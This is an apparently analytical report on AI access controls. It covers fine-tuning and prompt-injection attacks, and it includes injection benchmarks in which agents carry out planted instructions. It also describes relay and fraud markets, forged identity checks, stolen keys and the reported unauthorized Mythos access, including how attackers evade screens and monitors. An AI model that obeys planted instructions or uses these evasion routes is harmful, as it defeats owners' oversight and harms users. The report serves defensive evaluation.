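Providers now commonly run automatic classifiers over a customer's training data and reject uploads with too much flagged material, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated some of its harmless training on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the results suggested that the company had added safeguards. The service's log also recorded a safety evaluation, but the researchers could not see what it involved or what else OpenAI had done to the model, so they could not tell which measure had helped.

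*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that deliberate attackers could still use fine-tuning to make models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comply with nearly any harmful request, even though OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened the training data (Google's Vertex AI did not). The models tested included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The results are most relevant to services that still offer fine-tuning, and are weak evidence about newer models that customers cannot fine-tune.

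*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (October 2026) tested the screening step on its own by running the screening model LlamaGuard on 100 openly harmful training examples and 100 disguised ones. LlamaGuard flagged 87 of the openly harmful examples but only seven of the disguised ones.

Whether seven flags would be enough to block an upload depends on the provider's rule. A service that rejects any upload with a flagged example would have stopped both sets, while one that allows up to 10% flagged examples would have accepted the disguised set. But if a screen wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, the strict rule would reject an honest upload of 5,000 examples 99% of the time.

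In all these experiments, the person fine-tuning the model already has permission to do so. The results give an owner good reason to approve fewer people for fine-tuning than for ordinary queries, and to retest every tuned model before anyone uses it.

### Agents that read hostile text

Researchers measure prompt injection by hiding instructions in a web page, message or file that an honest user's agent will read, and counting how often the agent carries them out. Prompt injection remains a risk even if an owner approves only trustworthy people.

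*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest public test, a contest in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it. Participants could see the agent's entire conversation, which a real attacker often could not.

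Even the lowest rate is a concern for an agent that reads a lot. If each of 200 hostile messages has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Independence is doubtful, though, because an attack that fails once may keep failing, and some attacks in the contest worked on several models.

More capable models are not automatically safer. The contest's organisers found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. *INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, also found that capability alone did not make models resistant. Across its 40 long tasks, agents rarely refused a planted instruction outright. Safety classifiers designed for chat performed poorly on instructions buried in an agent's surroundings, as one would expect from Hardy's argument about lists of forbidden file names.

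Users cannot be relied on to notice successful attacks. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) measures both how often attacks succeed and how often they also stay hidden. One attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 41.8% of cases and both succeeded and stayed hidden in 34.7%, so about five out of six successes were covert. The simplest attack on the same model succeeded only 2.7% of the time. Because success rates vary so much between attacks, a single rate for a model means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers used.

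### Injection defences and what they cost

*INFUSE* found that strengthening the agent's standing instructions was the best single defence, although this affected some models' normal work more than others'. *Will the User Ever Know?* tested a similar defence, three warnings added to the agent's text, on four models. The warnings helped inconsistently, and sometimes not at all.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compared several defences against the same attacks. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, and least often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (11.1%). The table shows the averages across models.

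| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Sandwich | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but agents using it failed at most of their ordinary tasks. The isolation component of DRIFT was the best compromise between blocking attacks and completing tasks, though about one attack in 15 still succeeded.

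Progent's poor result is relevant here because Progent restricts which operations an agent may perform, much as an authorization rule would. It rarely blocked these attacks because the agent was using a tool that the task required, and the planted text changed details such as where to send a payment or message. Hardy's confused deputy failed in the same way.

The same study found that the familiar kind of injection, which tries to replace the agent's goal, was among the weaker ones. It succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 18.6% to 21.2% for three kinds that gave the agent false beliefs about other matters. A benchmark that tests only goal replacement would therefore make agents look safer than they are.

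Permissions work better when they cover the specific action. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. Without defences, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, took the unsafe action in 96.25% and 92.5% of attacks. With safety instructions alone, the models tested still took unsafe actions in 37.8% of the stronger attacks overall. A separate program that checked each action for proof of authorization stopped all of the unsafe actions.

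The program scored perfectly because none of the planted instructions came with the required authorization, but the benchmark did not include an attacker who could forge or obtain it. The result is evidence for putting the decision in a small program outside the model, as in Anderson's reference monitor, at least for tasks where the owner can say in advance what needs approval.

The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable, because each uses different models, tasks and definitions of success. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. In these comparisons, defences consistently reduce the risk, though the amount varies with the model and the attack.

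### Testing document and face checks

A trusted access programme that asks for a photo ID and a live selfie can wrongly accept a forged document or synthetic face, or wrongly refuse a genuine applicant. Both error rates matter, because a service could reject every forgery by rejecting everyone. Making the check stricter normally reduces wrongful acceptances and increases wrongful refusals.

Estimating how often a service accepts convincing forgeries requires many of them. If a tester submits 50 and the service rejects them all, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 6%, because a service with that rate would reject all 50 about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one forgery in 1,000 gets through, the tester would need to submit about 3,000 and have the service reject them all.

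Researchers find it hard to collect genuine identity documents because they contain sensitive personal information. *IDSPACE* (2026) offers software that generates artificial documents from a few examples, including forgeries with altered text, swapped photographs and mismatched fonts. But artificial documents can make a test misleading if they differ from real ones in ways unrelated to forgery. A detector might score well by recognising patterns the software leaves, then miss forgeries made by criminals.

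Tests of altered documents also don't cover a thief who presents someone else's genuine passport. The document check should accept the passport, so the service must catch the thief by comparing the photograph with the applicant's face and checking that the face belongs to a live person rather than a fake video.

Identity checks may wrongly refuse genuine applicants from some groups more often than others. The US General Services Administration studied commercial remote identity checks for fairness across demographic groups between August 2023 and April 2024. An average refusal rate can hide differences between groups. If a check refuses 2% of one group and 12% of another, and the first group makes up 90% of applicants, the overall rate is only 3%.

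An owner choosing an identity service should therefore ask for both error rates, the number and source of the forgeries, and separate results for different groups. The owner should also ask how recent the forgeries are, since image generators are improving quickly.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares misuse by vetted users with misuse by unvetted ones, which would be the most direct test of a trusted access programme. A model's owner could run this test by randomly assigning applicants to a full review or a simple registration, giving both groups the same model, and counting the cases of misuse in each group.

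The effect of vetting would be hard to measure because so few users are malicious. In the earlier illustration, vetting reduced their share from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. With 10,000 users in each group, the owner would expect ten malicious users without vetting and about one with it. If monitoring caught only a tenth of them, it would find about one in the first group and probably none in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial would also give unvetted people access to a dangerous model. The owner could reduce that problem by testing a permission that is less harmful if misused, but the result might not apply to the most dangerous permissions.

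In the meantime, the other experiments can partly answer the question. The fine-tuning and extraction tests estimate what a skilled person could do once approved, and so indicate how much harm each vetting mistake might cause. Identity tests can estimate how many impostors get through. Injection benchmarks measure a risk that vetting users barely reduces, so an owner should not count it among the harms that stricter review would prevent.

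These parts cannot be combined into a misuse rate, because laboratory tests begin with someone already trying to cause harm. The tests cannot measure how many such people would apply for access, or how many would give up once they learned they had to show a passport.

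## Measurements of fraud, resale and exposed models

Counts from live services cover people who actually tried to gain access, which laboratory tests cannot do. Most of the available counts concern limits on Chinese customers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and OpenAI also keeps its API closed to China. Many people in China still reach the models through accounts that hide who or where they are.

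### Anthropic's count of fraudulent accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the copying involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | Evidence specific to the company |
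|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

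MiniMax alone accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges. The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could generate in ordinary work. A quota strict enough to stop such an account would also stop many honest customers. Usage per account varied widely, though. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

The companies bought much of their access from commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts are among the 24,000, so adding the two figures could count some accounts twice.

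Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic published a summary of this evidence but not the records, so outsiders can do little to verify the attribution.

The total number of Claude accounts and the number of fraudulent applications that Anthropic rejected are both missing, so nobody can work out what share of accounts is fraudulent or what share of fraud the sign-up checks stop. The count also leaves out fraud that Anthropic didn't detect and people who gave up when they saw the checks.

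Anthropic competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes critics who thought the company was protecting its commercial position, or found the complaint hypocritical because AI developers train on other people's copyrighted work. These objections concern Anthropic's interpretation of the campaigns more than whether the accounts existed.

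In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the most commonly exploited routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. Companies often give such applicants easier terms to encourage them, which gives impostors an obvious reason to pose as them.

### The advisory of September 2026

Seven months later, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to the advisory, the companies distilled models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in campaigns that began no later than late 2024.

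The agencies describe the scale as billions of tokens across millions of requests, which is too imprecise to compare with Anthropic's count. They say the companies gained access through ordinary API accounts, cloud platforms, services that combine many models, relays, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams. An owner who monitors only its own API would miss part of this traffic.

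Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used. OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could use it without bypassing any access restriction.

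The agencies present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership, so they have a policy interest in showing that it is serious. The AI companies are probably among their sources. If so, the advisory is not fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic reported.

The agencies recommend that companies share information with each other and look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to users suspected of copying a model, but experiments by Allouah and colleagues give reason to doubt how much this would help.

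### Counting relays from outside

Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data, and that the number later grew to more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks. No hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them, so blocking any one company would have removed only a small part of the trade.

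The increase from 10,867 to 80,000 does not measure growth in the number of relays, because the researchers kept looking and would have found more even if nobody had set up a new one. Some of the relays may also not be businesses. Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies commonly use such proxies to store answers to repeated questions and reduce their bills.

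More than 99% of the first 10,867 relays ran one of two related open-source programs, which suggests that the researchers found them by recognising that software. If so, the scan could also have missed many relays running other software.

Team Cymru also measured traffic at a cluster of relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7 terabytes. The number of addresses may differ from the number of people, since an office may share one address and one person may use several.

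The researchers could not read the prompts or the answers because internet services normally encrypt these connections. An observer between the two ends can still record the addresses and the amount of data.

The traffic is hard to interpret without the text. Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but could not confirm distillation. Programmers who use AI assistants could produce a similar ratio, because the software sends long files and the conversation history with each request and often gets back a short edit. Someone collecting answers to train a model would probably want more text in return.

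The 81 gigabytes is also less than 1% of what customers uploaded to the 304 relays, so the traffic figures don't show where most of the data went. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. It works in threat intelligence, and large discoveries are good publicity for it. A scan from outside cannot count people in China who gave up on Claude instead of finding a relay.

### Who sells access, and at what price

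Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, studied the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk. She argues that Anthropic and the White House misread relays as a tool of a few AI companies, when they serve a much larger market of students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* supports her account of demand. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told its reporters that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

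Some merchants in this trade supply accounts in bulk, and others supply phone numbers for sign-up checks or ways to pay from China. Relay operators pool the accounts, replace banned ones and sell access to customers, some of whom resell it. Few people handle every step, so when one operator is banned, its suppliers and customers can still deal with another.

The sponsors of one relay program fit this description. Markovic lists 26 of them. Fifteen sell access through relays, seven sell connections that pass through home internet addresses, and two sell accounts.

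There is less evidence about the number of sellers. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of a Beijing office building as saying that six of the roughly 30 tenants there sold access to American models. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) opens with the same building and links to that article, so both accounts may rest on one person's remark.

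Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models, but Chainalysis acknowledged that the data could not confirm the reason for the increase. The company sells software for tracing cryptocurrency. Its survey does not include payments through WeChat, Alipay and other ordinary channels, which the services also accepted.

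Qian found access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price, with typical discounts of 70–90%. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) ranked 49 relays and found median discounts of 94.1% to 97.8% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60. That is about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, less than 2% of the official price, though Lenhard mistakenly describes it as 13 cents of usage per dollar spent.

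These are advertised prices. Lenhard drew partly on a forum where relay operators discuss their methods. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that nobody has independently verified some of her claims. Both report large discounts, but neither knows how much usage people bought at these prices.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

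A reseller can claim to offer one model and send the customer's requests to another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The team, led from the German research centre CISPA, found 17 resellers by searching the code that researchers publish with their papers. It then audited three in detail, testing eight models at each. Qian overstates the study's scope by describing it as an audit of all 17.

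A search of papers from two 2024 conferences found 92 projects that used language models through an API, and 21 of them (about 23%) used at least one reseller. This is one of the few rates available in this field. The projects came from AI researchers who had published their code, so the rate is weak evidence of how often other customers use resellers.

Zhang and colleagues used *fingerprinting* to identify hidden models. They sent each model a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In tests on servers they had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions.

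The resold model failed the fingerprint check in 11 of the 24 tests (45.83%). The table shows which model each reseller's answers most resembled.

| Model the customer chose | Reseller A | Reseller E | Reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
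| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | Correct | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Only four of the 11 mismatches point to a small open model from another developer, the kind of swap that would save a reseller the most money. Another four point to a newer or larger model from the same developer, which a reseller trying to cheat customers would have little reason to supply.

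Even the most striking mismatch is doubtful. The fingerprints of the GPT-5 sold by resellers A and E resembled that of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the resold models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same test. The fingerprints may be wrong in these two cases, or the resellers may have switched between models.

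In the study's most quoted result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of three resellers. All three resellers passed the fingerprint check for that model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they supplied the real model with its reasoning turned off or reduced to save money. Qian nevertheless cites the result as an example of model swapping.

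A later audit, *KBF* (2026), used factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and found that seven of 28 resold models did not match the advertised ones. Most of the mismatches were among premium Claude models, which the CISPA team had not tested. The other 21 passed, but a good imitation could also pass, and a reseller can switch models after the test.

Both audits suggest that resellers deliver the advertised model more than half the time. Resale therefore gets many people past the restriction, although a count of relays or customers overstates how many. The CISPA audit found no relationship between price and quality, but 24 tests are too few to rule out a modest one.

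The audit also suggests that Team Cymru may have missed some relays. Eleven of the 17 resellers ran on open-source software, but most of those used programs other than the two that dominated the scan. Zhang and colleagues have less commercial reason than a security company to report a large number. But they found their resellers through academic papers, and four of the 17 had closed before they wrote up the work.

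### What a low price says about the restriction

Resellers charge far less than Anthropic's official price, which they could not do if getting past its checks were very expensive. The low prices don't show that the checks barely matter, though. A reseller who bought usage at the official price and sold it for a tenth as much would lose money however easy the checks were to pass, so most of the discount must come from something else.

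Some of the supply may come from stolen payment cards, which let resellers use the model without paying. Qian could not establish how much. Resellers also use free trial credit, student and company discounts, and flat-rate subscriptions that they divide among several customers. For example, if a $200 subscription allowed as much use as $2,000 of API requests, a reseller could charge 10% of the API price and break even without stealing anything.

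Some relay operators may make their money by selling records of users' prompts and the model's answers, all of which pass through their servers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that this is the real business, but she could not verify it. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin circulate online, which is consistent with such sales but could have other explanations.

If a reseller supplies the genuine model and has no other income, its price limits how much the checks can be costing it. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $50 and provides $1,000 worth of usage before Anthropic bans it. The account then adds 5 cents to the cost of each dollar's worth of usage, which is compatible with a price of 10 cents. If Anthropic banned the account after $100 worth of usage, it would add 50 cents, and the reseller would lose money at that price. Low prices for the genuine model therefore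 suggest that fraudulent accounts are cheap, long-lived or both. A low price for a substituted model is not evidence about the checks, because the customer never gets access to the genuine model.

Price per request matters to people who send many requests, such as distillers and spammers. Someone with a single dangerous question could afford many times the official price. They would use a relay mainly because the provider sees the relay's account and address instead of their own.

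Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that a relay's operator can read every prompt and that customers may lose access without warning when the provider closes accounts. These risks probably deter some buyers even when the price is good, especially companies with confidential code, but none of the counts measures how many.

### After passport and selfie checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It required this check only for certain uses and for accounts its systems had flagged. Qian reported that she could still use Claude from mainland China without triggering the check.

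People in the trade discussed responding by forging documents or paying real people to take the check. Qian described agents who recruited people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America, a claim based on informal conversations and desk research. She found an earlier example in the trade around Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove each is a distinct human. Sellers had offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

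By November, sellers were openly advertising Claude accounts that Indonesians had verified. According to *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), the Hong Kong news site HK01 found them priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan, depending on the subscription. A widely shared post described a businessman who rode 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra to offer villagers cash for completing the verification. Nobody has independently confirmed the deals described in the post.

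At about seven yuan to the dollar, the accounts cost roughly $50 to $340. The most expensive account cost more than a month of Anthropic's $200 subscription, and the sellers offered no protection against a later ban. Relays were selling usage at a large discount. The comparison is rough because the advertisements may have covered different periods of service, but it suggests that identity checks made personal accounts expensive without doing the same to shared access.

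Forum users seem to have been less satisfied with forgery. They complained about the quality of AI-generated documents and warned that the sites making them might collect customers' photographs. Some Chinese users also said that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they passed the check. If these reports are representative, the checks forced sellers to find a willing person for each account, which is slower than generating a document. This may harm the recruits, since criminals could reuse their faces and documents for financial fraud.

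The trade was still going on in September, five months after the checks began, when Team Cymru published its count of relays. No comparable count exists from before April, so nobody can say whether the checks slowed the trade's growth.

Persona, the company that carries out Anthropic's checks, has published much larger numbers. In the first half of 2026 it analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud, from customers in many industries. In 86.2% of cases, someone had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation, and 76.5% of attempts involved no AI-generated picture. An owner who prepared only for deepfakes would therefore be addressing the less common kind of fraud.

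Persona's figures don't include the total number of selfies or the number of fakes it accepted. Persona sells identity checks, so it benefits from reporting a large number of rejections. The rejections also provide little information about recruited villagers, who would show their own faces and genuine documents. Catching them requires evidence from how an account is later used, such as signs that its supposed owner in Sumatra never controls it.

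### Stolen keys

Some outsiders use someone else's account instead of opening their own. Sysdig, a cloud security company, introduced the term *LLMjacking* for the unauthorized use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed interfaces. Researchers first documented such attacks in mid-2024. Identity verification does not prevent them, because the account belongs to a genuine customer, who is billed for the attacker's use.

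Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) gives the most extreme figures from that work as $100,000 in one day and nearly $1 million before anyone noticed. Organisations usually call in specialists after a serious loss, so these figures are weak evidence of the losses from a typical theft.

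Losses can build quickly, as in a case from the security company CrowdStrike described by Business Standard (2026). In May 2026, an intruder used a long-term access key to enter a company's cloud account, where the settings at first blocked the AI models. The intruder gained wider permissions, completed the steps required for model access, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 a second.

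The initial block worked, but the account also contained a way to remove it. Saltzer and Schroeder raise almost the same problem with O'Hara, who might be able to change his own permissions. The case also supports replacing long-term keys with short-lived credentials, as Anthropic plans to require for Defense Access.

Relays can also use stolen accounts. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes thieves who resell access to victims' accounts through proxy services. The entry cites Sysdig for the thefts and Anthropic for the relay networks, so it is not independent evidence of how often stolen accounts are resold this way.

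No source gives the number of model keys in use or the share stolen each year. Google, CrowdStrike and Sysdig all sell protection against these thefts. Their case reports also leave out stolen keys that expired before anyone tried to use them. An owner would need that evidence to judge whether short-lived keys are worth the trouble.

### Model servers without a password

Organisations that run a model on their own server sometimes connect the server to the internet without requiring a login. An outsider who has the server's address can then use the model without a stolen key or a false identity.

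Pillar Security measured interest in such servers by setting up decoys that looked like exposed AI systems. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. Pillar traced the activity to an organised operation that searched for open servers, checked that they worked, and sold access to them.

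Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so the count contains few honest visitors. But it measures attempts on Pillar's decoys, and one automated scanner can make thousands. It doesn't show how many real servers lack a password or how many of them intruders have used. Comparing these decoys with matching ones that had passwords would have shown how many attackers a simple login turns away. Pillar also sells AI security, so it benefits from attention to the problem.

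The danger of an open server depends on what it runs. Hosting a model requires its weights, which organisations often download from a public site. An intruder who uses such a model steals computing time but otherwise gets nothing they could not download for free. The danger is greater if the server passes requests to a commercial model using the organisation's key, or connects a model to private files and tools. The decoys included servers of this last kind, which link models to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

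### Ordinary accounts and restricted tiers

Almost all these figures concern ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, except one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. This may be the case in the government advisory, according to which Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable was available to anyone with an ordinary account.

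Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it could choose only from misuse it had found. The absence of a Mythos case is reassuring but weak evidence, because few people have had access to Mythos. The five leaks a year in the earlier illustration of 5,000 approved users would be easy to miss among 80,000 relays, and Team Cymru's scan could not show which models an account was allowed to use.

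The relay trade may also be a poor guide to the upper tiers. A relay works best with many interchangeable accounts that accept requests from anywhere, but the conditions for Red Team and Specialized Access include a limit on the number of users and the use of devices the organisation controls. A stolen or shared login at an approved company is a more plausible way in. The separate incident involving Mythos Preview is a single case, which is not enough to estimate a rate.

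The closest link between the February figures and special access is Anthropic's remark that impostors had exploited security research programmes. Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through those programmes, or whether any of them had reduced safeguards. With an ordinary relay account, the relay hides the customer's identity, but the model's usual refusals and filters still apply to each request. In the CISPA audit, the resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers to jailbreak attempts than Google's own service did, perhaps because they reasoned less well.

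## Case reports of restrictions that failed

Case reports can show how a particular restriction failed. This is rarely clear from counts of relays and fraudulent accounts, which measure how much access people obtain. The three cases below involve unauthorized use of a restricted model, an unauthorized change to a live chatbot, and the copying of weights that a company had shared with approved researchers.

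### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a small number of companies would get Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documentation it had viewed. *Anthropic's most dangerous AI model just fell into the wrong hands* (Weatherbed, 2026) reported that this person belonged to the group and worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

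Anthropic has confirmed much less than this person described, so the table separates the two accounts. Anthropic's account comes from its statement to Bloomberg and from CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The person's account comes from summaries of Bloomberg's article by Weatherbed, by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, and by Tom's Hardware in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

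| | What Anthropic said | What Bloomberg reported |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders used the model | It was investigating a report that they had | They had, regularly, from 7 April |
| Route | The report concerned one of its outside vendors' systems | The contractor's own access, plus a guess about the model's online location |
| Extent | No sign of a breach beyond the vendor's system | The group also reached other unreleased Anthropic models |
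| Purpose | No comment | Simple tasks such as making websites, but no cybersecurity work |
| End | No date | The group still had access when Bloomberg published |

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. The evidence about what the group did with it is much weaker, because it comes from a participant who had reason to make the group's use sound harmless. Anthropic's logs might settle the matter, but the company has not published them.

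Anthropic trusted the contractor to help evaluate its models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026). The activity took place on an external development platform, separate from the API that customers use, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim*. The group guessed the model's location from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data.

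Tom's Hardware reports that the intruders entered Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other attackers had compromised, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. It concludes that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was, which is too strong if Bloomberg's source is right. The location would have been little use without a login, and a vendor's login should not have given access to Mythos unless the vendor had permission to use it.

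The failed restriction seems to have been authorization. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, who said the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name. If so, the server accepted the vendor's login but did not check which models that vendor could use. Fry is an outsider, and Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation.

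An obscure name is a poor substitute for that check. One of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is that a system's protection should depend on keys and passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works, because an owner can guard and replace keys and passwords more easily. Under least privilege, a contractor who evaluates one model would have permission for only that model, so correctly guessing another model's location would just produce an error message.

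Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group used accounts and keys that vendors shared. Anthropic's statement does not mention this. Shared accounts would have made the group harder to notice, because each login would already have had several users.

Anthropic appears to have learned of the access from Bloomberg. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that the company could log and track use of its models and so should have been able to stop unauthorized access, especially with so few permitted users. He called the failure "entirely imaginable", since the security industry has dealt with similar ones for 20 years.

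The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks partly to escape notice, which would have worked against a monitor designed to detect hacking requests. A simpler rule would flag any Mythos request from an account not approved to use it, regardless of the request's content. This rule needs an accurate list of approved accounts, including those of any vendors with good reason to test the model.

The access lasted at least two weeks. Its end date and the outcome of Anthropic's investigation are not public. Neither Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), nor its 2 June announcement of the programme's expansion, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions the incident. Anthropic's security requirements for new members would not have closed the reported route, which ran through a supplier.

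That summer, Anthropic's offline monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This concerns Anthropic's internal systems, so it may not apply to the vendors' platform.

Members of Congress raised the incident in a letter to the National Cyber Director, which the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) published on 13 May. They noted that the incident was not a theft of the model's weights. They asked for a voluntary framework for giving defenders early access to powerful models, with clear terms for securing vendors' systems and revoking access after misuse. The requests are sensible, but the letter relies on press reports for its account of the incident.

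### Whether a leak was inevitable

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had access to Mythos, so he thought thousands of people probably did too, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

His arithmetic is sound, since even a small risk per person makes a leak likely within a year, as in the earlier calculation with 3,000 users. But the reported facts don't fit his explanation well. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that the group used a computer system reserved for Anthropic's vendors. If that is correct, the thousands of employees at Glasswing companies were not involved, and the group could have got in even if Glasswing had had only one member.

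The timing also weakens his argument. The earlier calculation gave an average of three leaks a year, so the chance of one on any particular day would be about 0.8%, yet the group got in on the day of the announcement. Leaks aren't spread evenly over the year, and people who hunt for unreleased models will try hardest when a famous one appears. But that makes the publicity and the weak check better explanations than the number of users.

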